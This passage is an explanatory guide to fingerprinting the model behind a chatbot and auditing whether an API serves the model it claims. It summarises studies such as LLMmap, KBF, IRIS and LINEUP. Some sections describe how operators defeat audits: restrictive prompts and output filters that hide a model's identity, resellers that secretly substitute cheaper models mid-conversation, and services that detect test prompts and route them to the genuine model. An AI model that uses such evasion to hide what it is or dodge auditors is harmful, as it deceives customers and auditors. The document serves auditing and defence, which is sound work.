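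The investigator can also use the question as a measurement by asking it many times of both the chatbot and reference models. Suppose Fern calls itself ChatGPT in 31 of 50 fresh conversations, a genuine copy of one candidate does so in 33 of 50, and a copy of another does so in 5 of 50. The difference between 31 and 33 could easily be due to chance. If the two underlying rates were equal, a gap as large as the one between 31 and 5 would arise less than once in a million times, so the second candidate, at least as the investigator ran it, does not behave like Fern. The first candidate remains possible, but so does any other model with a similar habit, including one trained on much the same text.

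The comparison is more reliable the more closely the two set-ups match. Hollis's system prompt could raise or lower the rate, and the investigator can only guess at its wording, so it helps to prepare the reference with several plausible prompts and see whether the result holds. Each trial needs a new conversation, because earlier messages can change a model's answers. The investigator should also collect both sets of answers at about the same time, in case an update changes one of the models.

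Stored replies can also distort the count. On a site like America.gov, ten identical answers within an hour might be one answer that the server saved and sent ten times. Spacing the trials more than two hours apart would prevent this on that site, unless other visitors' questions refreshed the stored copy. Varying the wording should also help, as long as the reference models get the same variations.

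## Naming an unknown base model from its answers

An investigator with no candidate model can compare the chatbot's answers with those of many known models and look for the closest match. Counting how often Fern calls itself ChatGPT was a small version of this. Other questions work better, partly because operators are less likely to dictate the answers to them in a system prompt.

### From a list of candidates to a match

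The investigator first lists the models that the chatbot could plausibly use. For Fern, the list would include models that companies often license or download, in several sizes and including recent releases. It would also include Larch if that name had turned up anywhere. A longer list takes more testing but is less likely to omit the true model.

Next, the investigator collects reference answers from a genuine copy of each candidate, using the developer's own API for a closed model. For an open-weight model, the investigator can run the published weights. As with questions about Fern's name, the reference models should answer under several plausible gardening prompts, with a new conversation for each trial. The investigator then scores how well each candidate's answers match Fern's.

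A likelihood ratio is one of the simplest scores. Suppose the question asks for a random digit. Model A answers "7" 80% of the time and model B does so 40% of the time. The chatbot answers "7" in 16 of 20 conversations. The ratio in favour of A is then

P(answers | A) / P(answers | B) = (0.8/0.4)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.6)⁴ ≈ 809.

If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A's probability is now 99.9%.

That figure assumes the true model is either A or B. Suppose a laboratory has just released model C, which answers "7" 70% of the time, and the investigator hasn't heard of it. If all three models were equally likely at the start, the same 20 answers would make A only about 63% likely, and C would have nearly all the remaining probability.

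Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. If the chatbot runs C, 200 conversations should produce about 140 sevens, and the likelihood ratio for A over B would be about 33 trillion, even though A is the wrong model. The investigator can catch the mistake by checking how well A fits the answers on its own. A would give 140 or fewer sevens in 200 conversations less than one time in a thousand, so the right conclusion is that the chatbot runs none of the candidates. This check is weak with only 20 conversations, because A would give 14 or fewer sevens about 20% of the time.

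### Questions that separate models

The best-known method of this kind is LLMmap, named after nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system from its responses to unusual network messages. To build it, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt and settings.

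Requests for harmful instructions worked well because each model tends to refuse in its own wording, which system prompts rarely change. Moral questions such as "Is racism wrong?" worked well for a similar reason. Other questions mixed several languages in one sentence. "Who created you?" was also useful, even when the answer was false. A search program picked a set of eight questions that worked well together from about 50.

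Pasquini and colleagues then simulated chatbots built on 42 model versions. They varied the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Some chatbots also used retrieval, which adds documents to the model's input, or included instructions to reason in steps. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise each model from 75 such set-ups, and tested it on system prompts it had not seen.

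The network identified the right version 95.3% of the time from all eight answers and about 90% of the time from the first three. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which the network tended to confuse with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tune of the same model. That error would matter little to an investigator who only wanted to identify the base model.

LLMmap's questions are unusual enough for an operator to notice. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much more ordinary ones that ask for a single word or number, such as a random animal or a favourite colour. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When each model was asked 30 times for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always answered 42, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o varied between 42, 37 and 57.

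Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Most models answered each version 30 times, and the more expensive ones answered 15 times. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies and M is the average of P and Q, then

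JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Models A and B in the earlier example are about 0.12 apart if "7" and "any other digit" are the only categories.

Averaged over all the questions, the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers was 0.140, compared with 0.463 for two different models. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers were only 0.141 from those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, about as close as two batches of answers from the same model. This is good evidence that the two are connected, though answer frequencies can't show how. Bruckner presents the match as a statistical finding rather than an accusation.

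Bruckner had more control over the models than the user of a consumer app has. He or she used a system prompt that required one-word answers, kept the temperature constant, and had the models answer without reasoning first. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, because hidden reasoning can change how often a model gives each answer. An investigator could reword a question, for example by asking Fern and the reference models to pick a bed from 1 to 10 for some tomatoes. Bruckner expects reworded questions to work but has not tested them.

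Repeating a question dozens of times can also be impractical if an app limits free messages. *FLIPS* (2026) tries to get more information from each reply by asking for a random-looking sequence of two given symbols. A model that strongly favours one symbol at some point in the sequence produces patterns that standard tests of randomness can detect. *One Sequence Is Enough* reports that this method was right less than 70% of the time when it had only one answer and 237 model set-ups to choose from. That paper tries to improve on this by asking for a sequence of whole numbers, which gives a classifier more information.

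### Recognising a model from ordinary conversation

When an investigator can't choose the questions, perhaps because the only evidence is old transcripts, a passive classifier can work from whatever the chatbot wrote. It learns patterns in each candidate model's writing, such as common words and reply length, from text whose source is known. Bruckner cites an earlier classifier that identified which of five models wrote a full chat reply 97% of the time.

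White and colleagues built a nearly passive classifier that reached 98% accuracy with six base models. A small Qwen model acted as the customer and steered each conversation through one of 70 topics, mostly in customer support and negotiation. The questions were ordinary, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a test. The classifier counted words, short strings of characters and punctuation marks, and measured reply length. It could even tell OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time.

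To reach that accuracy, White and colleagues generated 240,000 conversations from the six models under 40 system prompts, about 1,000 for each combination. They describe holding back conversations for testing but, for this experiment, not whole system prompts, which Pasquini and colleagues did hold back. If the classifier was trained on every prompt, the 98% may overstate its accuracy on a product with a different system prompt. White and colleagues also talked to five real airline assistants, but couldn't score the classifier on them because the airlines don't disclose their base models.

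Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, tested active and passive methods on 1,000 simulated apps, each running one of 14 models, with system prompts that neither method had seen. They trained a passive classifier on the models' replies to 5,000 everyday requests, and retrained LLMmap, the active method, on the same models. With ten answers, the passive classifier identified the model correctly 79.4% of the time and LLMmap 74.4%. A weighted average of their probabilities was right 86.5% of the time.

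Combining the two methods helped more than collecting extra answers. With one answer for each method, the combination reached 80.5%, better than either method alone with ten. The methods presumably make different mistakes, so an investigator with a limited number of messages should probably divide them between odd questions and ordinary ones.

LLMmap did much worse here than in the original experiment, even though it had to distinguish only 14 models instead of 42. Bhardwaj and Mishra had to write their own system prompts because the original set was not fully public, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, accuracy on one set of simulated apps is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

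Bhardwaj and Mishra also had a language model ask each app about its identity and rephrase the questions when the answers revealed too little. This method identified the right model only 31.6% of the time.

### What the rest of the product does to accuracy

A real product gives the model more instructions and material than most of these experiments did. *From Lab to Wild* (Siposova, 2026), a study for Lasso Security, which sells AI security products, tested how much this matters. Siposova ran LLMmap on 13 models inside three agents: a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant. Each model also answered on its own, with no system prompt or tools.

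| Set-up | Exact model named | Exact model or its family named | Exact model among the five best matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Agent with its normal prompt and tools | 51.3% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Agent told to reply only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Agent with a restrictive prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% | 35.9% |

Each row covers only 39 tests, so the drop from 61.5% to 51.3% could easily be chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the restrictive prompt had a statistically significant effect. The fall in the German row needs a bigger test, but it is large enough to be a reason for collecting reference answers in the language the chatbot uses. Translating the chatbot's replies instead would replace the model's word choices with the translator's.

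The restrictive prompt told the model not to identify itself, to follow a rigid format and to use a tool on every turn. Siposova did not test these instructions separately, so any one of them could have caused most of the drop in accuracy. The normal agents also combined tools, memory and retrieval, so these results don't show how much retrieval alone would reduce accuracy.

Pasquini and colleagues varied the system prompts and included some retrieval when they measured LLMmap's accuracy, although Siposova describes their result as one for bare models. The drop Siposova found therefore doesn't simply show the effect of putting a model inside a product. LLMmap also scored below its published accuracy when Siposova tested it on the models alone. Siposova accessed all the models through one provider, whose settings may have contributed.

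LLMmap reports how far the chatbot's answers are from each candidate's, and how much closer the best match is than the next. For bare models and normal agents, correct matches tended to be closer and have a larger lead than wrong ones, but with the restrictive prompt or the German replies, neither measure separated correct matches from wrong ones. An investigator who gets an apparently strong match from a tightly controlled chatbot should therefore confirm it with another method.

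Siposova also had an AI agent question the product and guess its model. The agent was right in 7.7% of tests with the normal prompt and 2.6% with the restrictive one. About 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT models, although only four of the 13 models were. An investigator who pastes a transcript into a chatbot and asks which model wrote it may run into the same bias.

Filters can hinder identification as much as prompts can. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an operator who scanned each reply for a model's name or the wording of a refusal, then replaced any suspicious reply with a fixed sentence or another model's answer. Either replacement cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Another model's answer lowered accuracy more because it pointed to the wrong candidate, while the fixed sentence only removed information. But when the researchers avoided the questions that triggered the filter,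 accuracy returned to about its usual level. Random everyday requests also worked well, though it took more of them, and an operator would struggle to block them without making the chatbot useless.

Telling a model to hide its identity may not remove its style either. Dietrich (2026) studied political analysis by groups of AI agents and found that using prompts to anonymise the models did not remove the signs of which model was writing.

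Routers create a different problem because the chatbot has no single base model to find. If a router sent half of the random-digit questions to model A and half to model B, the chatbot would answer "7" about 60% of the time, which matches neither model. Bhardwaj and Mishra describe products that route messages this way, and others that pass one model's output to a second model for rewriting. Their test apps used one model each, so their accuracy figures don't cover either case. If a router chooses by subject or difficulty, the investigator can score short factual questions and long reasoning tasks separately. A different match for each type would suggest a router, unless a single reference model shows the same split when it answers both types.

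### When the true model is not on the list

Lists of reference models soon go out of date because new models appear often. LLMmap's original 42 reference models were all available by 2024. Siposova's list of 13 includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, but none of the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses.

LLMmap has an open-list version that converts a model's eight answers into a row of numbers, called a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model's signature without retraining the network. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by leaving each model out of training and adding its signature afterwards. The tool identified these models correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 91% for models included in training.

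A model with no signature in the database is harder to identify. Pasquini and colleagues built a separate classifier to tell whether a chatbot's model was in the database, and it was right about 82% of the time. If that rate applied equally to listed and unlisted models, and 20 out of 100 chatbots used unlisted ones, the classifier would correctly flag about 16 of those 20 but also wrongly flag about 14 of the other 80. A flag is therefore a reason to look for more candidates, but seldom enough to publish as a finding by itself.

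If a model is missing from the reference collection, its closest match may still indicate its family. Bruckner removed each model from the collection in turn and found that the closest remaining model belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for guessing in proportion to family size. The three closest matches for Cogito v2.1, which Deep Cogito trained from a DeepSeek base model, were also all DeepSeek models.

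But a family match can also be wrong. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training, which can erase the patterns a model inherits from its base. If Tessel had trained Larch that heavily, Fern might match another laboratory's model better than its own base.

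An investigator can estimate this risk before messaging Fern. They can remove one candidate from the list, treat its answers as the unknown chatbot's, and check whether the method returns "none of these" or names the wrong model with high confidence. Repeating this for every candidate gives an error rate for that list and set of questions. Reporting "the closest of the 60 models tested" is also safer than giving only a name.

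### Agents that use a web browser

Some chatbots can operate a web browser for the user, and the way they do it may help to identify the model. An investigator could set up a website, ask a chatbot to carry out tasks on it, and record its clicks, scrolling and typing. The investigator would not need to see any of the text that the model produces.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and 1,050 tasks. The models all used the same harness to look up answers on Wikipedia or choose products on Amazon. The researchers trained a classifier on 41 measurements from each session, including the pauses between actions and how far down a page the model scrolled.

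The reported identification score of "up to 96% F1" is for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia tasks. F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names a model with the share of that model's sessions it finds. Averaged over all 14 models, F1 was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, still far better than the 7% or so that guessing would give.

Timing was the most useful information. Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced accuracy, but Lugoloobi and colleagues recovered most of it by retraining the classifier on delayed sessions. The classifier then relied more on what the models did, such as where they clicked. It also needed fairly long sessions, with average F1 rising from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after 100.

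The harness is a bigger obstacle for anyone investigating a commercial product. A classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised the average F1 to between 74% and 81%, but this requires examples of the candidate models in each harness. An outsider usually can't run other companies' models in a chatbot's private harness to collect those examples, so the method probably can't identify the model behind most consumer products yet.

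The classifier was also much weaker when the true model was missing from the list. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out each model in turn and measured how well the classifier could tell its sessions from those of the other 13. Most AUC values were above 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of tasks. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to name when it was on the list, but when it was left out it scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets, which means the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

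## Testing whether the named model is really answering

To verify the model, an auditor compares the service's answers with those of the reference model. If the service runs that model as described, the two sets should differ only by chance. The auditor measures the difference and works out how often chance alone would produce one at least as large.

Researchers designed most of these tests for APIs. Hollis could use one on Cumulo, with a genuine copy of the fine-tune from Tessel as the reference. An outside investigator who has only the Fern app would have to guess the system prompt, and a wrong guess could make the service fail the test even if it runs the named model.

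### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats verification as a two-sample test, a check of whether two batches of data come from the same source. The auditor chooses the prompts that matter. Let P(y|x) be the probability that the genuine model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the probability that the service does. The null hypothesis is again that P and Q are equal, here for all of the chosen prompts. A pass therefore covers only those prompts, so a service that passes on encyclopedia text might still send coding prompts to another model.

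The test measures the gap between P and Q with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. This needs a kernel, k, which is a rule for scoring how alike two answers to the same prompt are. The formula is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)],

where p and p′ are separate answers from the genuine model, q and q′ are separate answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. If the service runs the genuine model, answers are as similar between the two sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

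The simplest kernel scores a pair of answers 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt asks for either 3 or 7, and the genuine model picks 7 in 80% of its answers while the service picks it in 40%. Two genuine answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two of the service's answers match 52% of the time, and a genuine answer matches one of the service's 44% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to a model's choices among tools.

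This kernel doesn't work well for paragraphs, because a model almost never writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two answers have the same token, or the same character if the models have different tokenizers. Their kernel could in theory miss a real difference, but it needs far fewer answers.

The auditor also needs to know how large an MMD can arise by chance. In a permutation test, they pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the MMD. They repeat this many times, and the p value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. Suppose the genuine model answers 7 four times and the service answers 3 four times. There are 70 ways to divide eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the 7s from the 3s completely, so the p value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

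Gao and colleagues tried the method on five models, using 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet. They compared each original model with altered versions. Some had a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets a company recognise its model's text. Others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With ten answers per prompt and a false positive rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%.

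Swapping in a completely different model was easier to detect, and the test detected it every time except between models in the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through the training data, even when that data was code and the test used Wikipedia. A test like this might therefore reveal that Cumulo was running plain Larch instead of Tessel's fine-tune.

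The method needs only the text of the answers. An auditor can check for changes over time by using the service's earlier answers as the reference. When Gao and colleagues tested commercial APIs in 2024, each audit cost less than a dollar in fees.

### Ranking answers with the model's weights

Cai and colleagues compared equality tests with text classifiers, identity questions, benchmark scores and log-probability checks. An equality test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected some disguised substitutions but missed others. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence when the service returned them.

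An auditor who has the reference model's weights can get some of the same information from text alone, by calculating how likely that model would be to write the service's answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this idea. At each point in an answer, the reference model ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The auditor finds the rank of the token the service used, takes the logarithm of that rank, and averages these values over the answer. A low score means the service mostly used tokens that the reference model ranked near the top.

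For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and m answers from the reference model (usually 100), and scores them all. The position of the service's answer among the others is

r = (1/m) × (number of reference answers with a lower score + U × number of ties),

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 reference answers and ties with none, r is 0.37. When the service runs the genuine model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts, about ten values should fall in each tenth of the range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures any departure from this even spread:

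ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²,

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. A large ω² gives a small p value.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD, giving each test 100 answers from the service. They raised the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. An average near 1 therefore means a test detects the altered model even when few requests are sent to it.

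| Alteration | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that switches off safety rules | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| Weights reduced to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

The first row shows that a system prompt can easily make the right model fail. The last row seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose MMD test worked well against 8-bit weights. They used 250 answers instead of 100, allowed longer ones, and altered every answer, so their test had much more evidence.

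Both tests were set to raise false alarms 5% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of graphics card, the rank test flagged it in 6–9% of trials and MMD in 8–14%. Formatting caused a worse error. One host's API removed the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one place, and MMD flagged the API in every trial. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%. An auditor should look for trivial differences like this one before running a test that compares characters.

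The rank test needs 100 calls to the service and 10,000 reference answers, which Zhu and colleagues produced on a single graphics card. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it for closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude. Neither this test nor MMD can establish which model produced the answer in a particular screenshot. *DiFR* (2025) explains that both check whether answers fit the reference model's distribution, without reproducing the random choices behind any one answer.

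### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Most models know common facts, and their answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. Some questions between these extremes get a consistent answer from one model but tend to get different answers from others. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions to verify models. The consistent answer doesn't have to be right. If Larch always says that a small botanical garden opened in 1911 when it opened in 1904, a service that runs Larch should also answer 1911.

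To find these questions, the auditor asks the official API to suggest obscure subjects with a number attached, such as a date. The auditor turns the suggestions into short questions, asks each one again under different prompts and settings, and keeps those that always get the same answer. Fang and colleagues tested this method on four models. Each model repeated its recorded answers 84–93% of the time, while the other three matched them only 44–79% of the time. Common facts separated the models less well, because other models matched the recorded answers 78–96% of the time. With very obscure facts, a model repeated its own answers only 39–45% of the time.

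The auditor next puts the chosen questions to the official model once more and counts how often it disagrees with its recorded answers. The 99% upper confidence limit on that rate, p₀, is the highest error rate that the auditor will excuse. If k of the service's n usable answers disagree with the record, the p value is

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀.

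Suppose Larch gives inconsistent answers to 6 of 200 questions, or 3%. The upper limit is then about 7.1%, and the auditor would reject Cumulo's claim after 21 or more disagreements in 200. If Cumulo does run the model and has the same 3% disagreement rate, it would have that many disagreements in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. The calculation assumes that disagreements on different questions are independent, which may not hold if many questions cover the same subject.

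Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial models and on 155 swaps to a model in the same price band or a cheaper one. It detected every swap and wrongly flagged none of the genuine models. With only 16 trials, the false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. A later round with newer models also produced no false alarms in 28 trials, which lowers that limit to about 10%.

KBF needs only text from the service and the official API, so it works on closed models. Preparing questions for six leading models cost $7.07 in total. A single audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive models in the two rounds. Some models don't have enough suitable facts, though. When Tian tried a smaller version of the method on OLMo, an open-weight model, only six questions got stable answers.

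### Services that substitute only some answers

A reseller could send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. If the share sent to the cheaper model is ε, the service's answers follow

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the genuine model's distribution and R is the substitute's. When ε is 10%, nine out of ten answers that the auditor collects are genuine.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, designed a test called IRIS for this case. It asks for random numbers or strings, and a classifier judges each answer from 179 measurements, such as how often each symbol appears. Answers that look unusual for the genuine model count as "tells". The auditor measures beforehand how often the genuine model and a likely substitute produce tells, and estimates the share of substituted answers as

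ε ≈ (f − a)/(b − a),

where f is the service's rate of tells, a is the genuine model's and b is the substitute's. If the genuine model produces tells 2% of the time and the substitute 60%, then 16 tells in 80 answers (20%) suggest that the service substitutes about 31% of its answers.

IRIS also calculates and fixes the number of answers the audit will need before contacting the service, so an auditor can't keep asking questions until chance produces a suspicious result. In a test on 17 commercial models, halving the share of substituted answers roughly doubled the number needed, from 8 answers at a 40% share to 64 at a 5% share.

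Those figures measure how well IRIS could rank honest and mixed services without a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off and 80 answers, it detected a substitute model that gave 30% of the answers 85% of the time, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest services. Zhang and colleagues calculated the 85% from 218 of 272 pairs of models, excluding pairs that IRIS could barely tell apart. If IRIS had missed every substitution in the excluded pairs, the rate across all 272 would be 68%. When the substitute was not among the models that IRIS had learned to recognise, the detection rate on the 218 pairs fell to 78%.

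An IRIS audit of this size requires 80 short answers from the service, plus reference answers from the genuine model and possible substitutes. It doesn't require access to weights or log-probabilities.

Fang and colleagues also adapted KBF to mixed traffic. When each batch of questions was asked twice, KBF reached a 95% detection rate once budget substitutes handled 15–34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes of the same class as the genuine model had to handle 22–55% of requests for the same detection rate. Both teams simulated the mixing by drawing answers at random from the two models. A real reseller might instead choose the model by subject or customer, so an auditor could get a very different share of substituted answers than other customers do.

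### Switching models during a conversation

Tian studied a reseller that answers the first four turns of a conversation with the genuine model and the rest with a cheaper one. Most chat APIs don't remember earlier messages, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every turn, which makes later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after turn four cut the reseller's bill by 52–61%.

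Substitutes were also harder to detect when they took over mid-conversation. A text classifier detected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in place of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from Sonnet's developer, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

Tian found that the new model picks up the style of the earlier replies. When a third model rephrased Sonnet's turns before the switch without changing their content, much of the effect disappeared. The detection rate for DeepSeek fell less when the genuine model was GPT-6.1 Sol, from 98% to 92%. Training the classifier on switched conversations raised the rate for DeepSeek in place of Sonnet to 83%, but it didn't help with MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data.

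Long conversations also change how the genuine model answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B chose "3" 94% of the time in a new conversation, but "7" 77% of the time in a long one. An auditor who compared the long conversation with new ones would wrongly conclude that someone had replaced the model. Tian ran an MMD test this way on nine models that had not been replaced, and it wrongly reported a replacement in 55–100% of repetitions, depending on the model. A test based on questions about random numbers wrongly flagged Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and Gemma in all of them.

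Tian's remedy, LINEUP, gives the reference model the same conversation. At each turn under test, the auditor sends the whole history, including any replies that a substitute may have written, to the official API m times. A scoring rule, such as a text classifier, measures how much each reply looks like the genuine model's work. LINEUP then ranks the service's reply, y, among the official ones:

u = [L + V × (T + 1)]/(m + 1),

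where L is the number of official replies that score lower than y, T is the number that tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, its reply is just one more from the same model, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and works as a p value. A small u means that the reply looks less like the genuine model than the official replies do.

If a service's reply scores below all four official replies, then L = 0 and T = 0, so u = V/5, which falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. A test on a single turn can therefore detect at most 25% of substitutions at the 5% level, however good the scoring rule is.

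LINEUP gets around this by combining several turns with a method from the statistician Ronald Fisher. For k turns, Fisher's statistic is

F = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ).

One turn with u = 0.1 gives F = 4.6, which is below the 5% limit of 5.99 for a single turn. Four such turns give F = 18.4, above the limit of 15.5 for four turns. An honest service would produce a value at least this high about 1.8% of the time, so four mildly suspicious replies together are fairly strong evidence.

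In tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of conversations in which the named model was answering. The 16 calls to the official API cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol. The matched reference seems to matter more than the ranking. A version that used MMD on the same references detected every substitution and had a 5% false positive rate, but it also needed a model that turns text into numbers.

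The auditor has to use the service's settings and collect the official replies at about the same time. In an earlier run with a delay of two to four days, LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. That many would occur by chance about 12% of the time even without a delay, so this is only weak evidence that the delay caused the errors. LINEUP also needs the full conversation as the model received it. Hollis could supply this for Fern, but an outside investigator can't see the system prompt or anything the harness adds.

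### A different model or different settings

A service might fail an equality test without substituting another model. It may add a system prompt, use a higher temperature or store the weights at lower precision, or the developer may have released an update since the auditor collected the reference answers.

Fang and colleagues tested how much this matters by running five models under six set-ups, some with higher temperatures, added documents or system prompts for jobs such as customer support. Besides the tests already described, they included ZeroPrint, which measures how much a model's answers change when the question changes slightly.

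| Test | Substitutions detected, of 60 | Genuine models flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | 60 | 0 |
| Model Equality Testing | 60 | 29 |
| IRIS | 48 | 6 |
| LLMmap | 46 | 19 |
| ZeroPrint | 45 | 23 |

KBF had an advantage here, because its designers ran the comparison and it keeps only questions whose answers stay the same when settings change. IRIS also did worse than in its own designers' experiments, probably because the two teams set it up differently. Even with ordinary settings, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine models, which would almost never happen if its false positive rate were really 1.7%. Still, the results for Model Equality Testing clearly show that a difference in answers doesn't always mean a different model.

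An auditor can make a test less sensitive to settings such as temperature by choosing what to measure. When Tian used a text classifier to score replies, LINEUP rejected 0–14% of honest sessions that had a changed temperature, an added system prompt or lower-precision weights. When Tian scored replies by their probability under the genuine model, LINEUP rejected every session with a changed temperature. A classifier is therefore better for finding out which model is answering, while probabilities are better for checking that a host uses the exact settings it promised. Zhang and colleagues likewise excluded temperature changes from what IRIS should detect. IRIS estimated that 4% of answers came from a substitute model after a change in temperature alone, compared with 53% after a real swap.

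**Precision.** Opinions differ on whether a quantised model is still the same model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines identity as a model's family and size, so it does not count a lower-precision version as a substitution. A customer who had paid for full precision might disagree. Gao and colleagues used two references, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and rejected a service only if it differed significantly from both. If Cumulo's contract with Hollis allowed 8-bit weights, Hollis could add an 8-bit reference. Adding a reference makes a false accusation less likely, but it also makes a real substitution harder to detect.

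**Updates.** An auditor can check for an update by comparing the official API's current answers with its earlier ones. If the official API and the service changed in the same way at about the same time, an update is the likely explanation. If only the service changed, the auditor should ask the host about its settings and software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for APIs that return log-probabilities. The test requests a single token at a time and averages its log-probability over repeated requests. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it will also pick up many harmless changes.

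After a failed test, the auditor can run the reference model at several temperatures and precisions to see whether any combination fits the service's answers. If one does, a change of settings is enough to explain the failure. Otherwise, an identification test can show whether another known model fits better. A service that fails against its named model and closely matches a cheaper one is much more suspicious than one that only fails. Even then, the chance that an accusation is right depends on how common substitution is.

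### Tests that resemble ordinary use

An operator that recognises a test, such as a question about the model's identity, can send it to the genuine model. Repeated requests for random numbers are nearly as easy to spot, and a test that anyone can download gives the operator a list of prompts to watch for.

Auditors should therefore prefer prompts that look like normal traffic. The rank test works on real users' messages, and LINEUP works on turns of an ordinary conversation. KBF's factual questions are also hard to spot. Tian's filter for test questions caught none of the KBF-style ones without examples, and 40% with one example. An auditor can write new questions for each audit, and Fang and colleagues found that KBF still detected substitutions when they reworded the questions or asked them one at a time.

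It also helps to spread the questions over time, mix them with real work and keep the scoring rule private. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that KBF offers no guarantee against an operator that recognises every question. The same limit applies to any test that relies only on a service's answers, which is one reason some researchers use secure hardware.

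## Tracing the fine-tune and the hidden instructions

Suppose an investigator has good evidence that Fern runs on Larch or a closely related model. Hollis might be using Northlight's published model with a gardening prompt, or a version that somebody has trained further. The investigator often can't tell which from Fern's answers alone.

An unchanged model with weights θ and hidden instructions s gives answer y to message x with probability P_θ(y|s, x). A fine-tune with new weights θ′ and no instructions gives that answer with probability P_θ′(y|x). The investigator sees only x and y, and the two sets of probabilities can be almost the same. A company can make them match closely on purpose by collecting the model's answers with the instructions and training it to give the same answers without them.

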